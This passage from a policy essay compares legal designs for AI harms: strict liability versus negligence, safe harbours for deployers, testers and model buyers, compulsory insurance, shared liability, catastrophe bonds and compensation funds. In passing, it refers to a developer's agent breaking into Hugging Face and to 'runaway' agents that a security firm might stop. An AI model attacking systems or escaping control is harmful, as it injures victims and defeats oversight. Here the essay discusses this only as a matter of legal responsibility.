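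Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how developers make particular design decisions. For example, a strictly liable developer has a reason to make its model refuse requests for code that could either test a network or attack it, even if nearly all users are honest. A grant for releasing the model doesn't change that. The government would have to subsidise the specific ability, which would be very hard to do well. This objection is a serious problem for strict liability for misuse. It is weaker when a developer's own agent attacks someone, because there is little social benefit to preserve.

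Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect if it increases their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

The three main positions are closer on the Hugging Face break-in than they first appear. Weil would make OpenAI strictly liable, and Ball's shield would not protect it. Ramakrishnan would let a case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model had done something closely resembling a crime. He would also extend negligence law to some purely economic losses from such behaviour. The main disagreement is about misuse by customers, which a developer has less control over.

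### Designs closer to brownfields law

Lawmakers could also protect people who are more like the buyers and lenders than developers are, or make sure there is money for victims. The table shows who would pay for harm caused by a developer's carelessness.

| Design | Who pays first | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Protect deployers who use a system properly | Developer | Victims, if the developer is insolvent |
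| Protect outside testers and repairers | Developer | Victims, if the developer is insolvent |
| Protect the buyer of a failed developer's models from old claims | The failed developer's remaining assets | Victims |
| Publicly funded assessment | Whoever is liable now | Victims, if that party is insolvent |
| Government support for insurers | Insurers, up to a limit | Taxpayers, then the developer or victims |
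| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, up to the policy limit | Developer, then victims |
| Shared liability | Developer | Other frontier developers |
| Compensation fund | All developers through a levy, or taxpayers | Victims, if the fund runs out |

A clinic can investigate a diagnostic tool before buying it, as Evans did with the plating works. A law could protect a clinic that checked how well the tool worked on patients like its own, followed the developer's instructions, and reported failures. These duties would have to continue after the purchase, because an update might change how the tool behaves. Ashley's case shows how harshly small mistakes can be punished, so a clinic that installed one update late should be liable for the harm the delay caused, but not for every fault in the tool.

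People who test other companies' models are more like the volunteers at abandoned mines. They did not create the danger, and a developer might sue them for breaking its terms of use or bypassing its safeguards. A safe harbour could cover testers who follow published rules, avoid real people's data, and report faults to the developer before making them public. It should leave them liable for damage they cause through carelessness, since the Gold King spill shows that well-meant work can make things worse.

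The same protection could apply to a security firm that stops a runaway agent or repairs an abandoned open-weight model. Volunteers who clean up mines have to wait for a permit, but waiting for one during an attack would take too long, so the law would have to set the conditions in advance. One condition could be that the firm acted reasonably given what it knew at the time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses a safe harbour for audited companies. A company that found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it could receive a lower penalty or immunity, except in serious or bad-faith cases. This would give developers a reason to look for problems. If the relief applied only to government penalties, it would not reduce the compensation victims could claim.

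A safe harbour could protect the buyer of a bankrupt developer's models from claims over harm the models caused before the sale. Unlike buried solvents, a model on a private server does nothing until somebody runs it, so the buyer should be fully responsible for any harm it causes after being restarted. The protection would still help a careful company take over a useful system, but earlier victims would have to rely on whatever the bankrupt developer had left.

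Public money could pay for inspections, as EPA's assessment grants do. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and the model that helped it investigate came from the same family as one involved in the attack. That does not mean METR's findings were biased, but an investigator is more independent if it doesn't need the company's help. The credits were worth less than EPA's normal $500,000 limit for cleaning up one brownfield.

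Public funding would not guarantee good tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. That danger is much greater if passing a test also brings immunity. Without immunity, a poor test may create false confidence, but victims can still sue.

### Insurance, shared liability and compensation funds

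Insurers do not need a version of the 1996 Act, because they owe only what they agreed to cover. They could provide some of the supervision that Ball wants from private certifiers. Weil would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose money if it judged a developer's safety too leniently.

In the worked example, a developer with only $10 million would release the agent carelessly even under full liability, because it could not lose more than that. Suppose the law made it buy $50 million of cover from an insurer that could see its precautions. A fair premium would be $2 million if the developer took care and $5 million if it did not, so it would take care. It would still expect to gain $0.6 million, and the hospital group could recover up to $60 million after an attack. Requiring cover for the full $100 million would stop the release, because the premium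 would be at least $4 million.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues against an insurance requirement that applies to many companies, sets a limit of around $100 million and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Large developers could meet such a requirement through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so have little reason to challenge the parent. Trout would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance and would ban captives. The insurance would have to cover at least about $2 billion of specified catastrophic harm.

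Ordinary insurers probably would not sell policies that large. Trout expects the market to struggle above $500 million, and even a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide a joint scheme if they refused. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research. His proposal also depends on insurers being able to judge a risk they are now excluding from many policies.

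Another proposal, published by Lawfare, would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. A careful developer might then have to pay for damage caused by a careless rival, as Cole did for Ash and Birch. But AI developers, like reactor owners, could press each other to be more careful, while Cole could do nothing about waste already in the ground.

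A compensation fund would be simpler for victims, but Trout thinks it would be the worst option for safety. Trout cites a US fund for oil spills whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel. Like the Superfund taxes, a fixed levy would not reward developers for taking care. The fund would harm safety less if it could pay victims and then recover the money from the responsible developer, as EPA can under Superfund. Trout considers a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

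Investors could provide some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe happened, they would lose their money, which would be available even if the developer was bankrupt. Investors would demand higher payments from a dangerous developer, but only if they could recognise the danger.

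None of these arrangements could pay for the largest disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and accepts that no private pool of capital could cover that. He suggests sharing some of the cost with the government, as the US does for terrorism insurance, while keeping public oversight of risks that insurers cannot price. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but also wants oversight, with the government or neutral experts having the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks before anyone is hurt.
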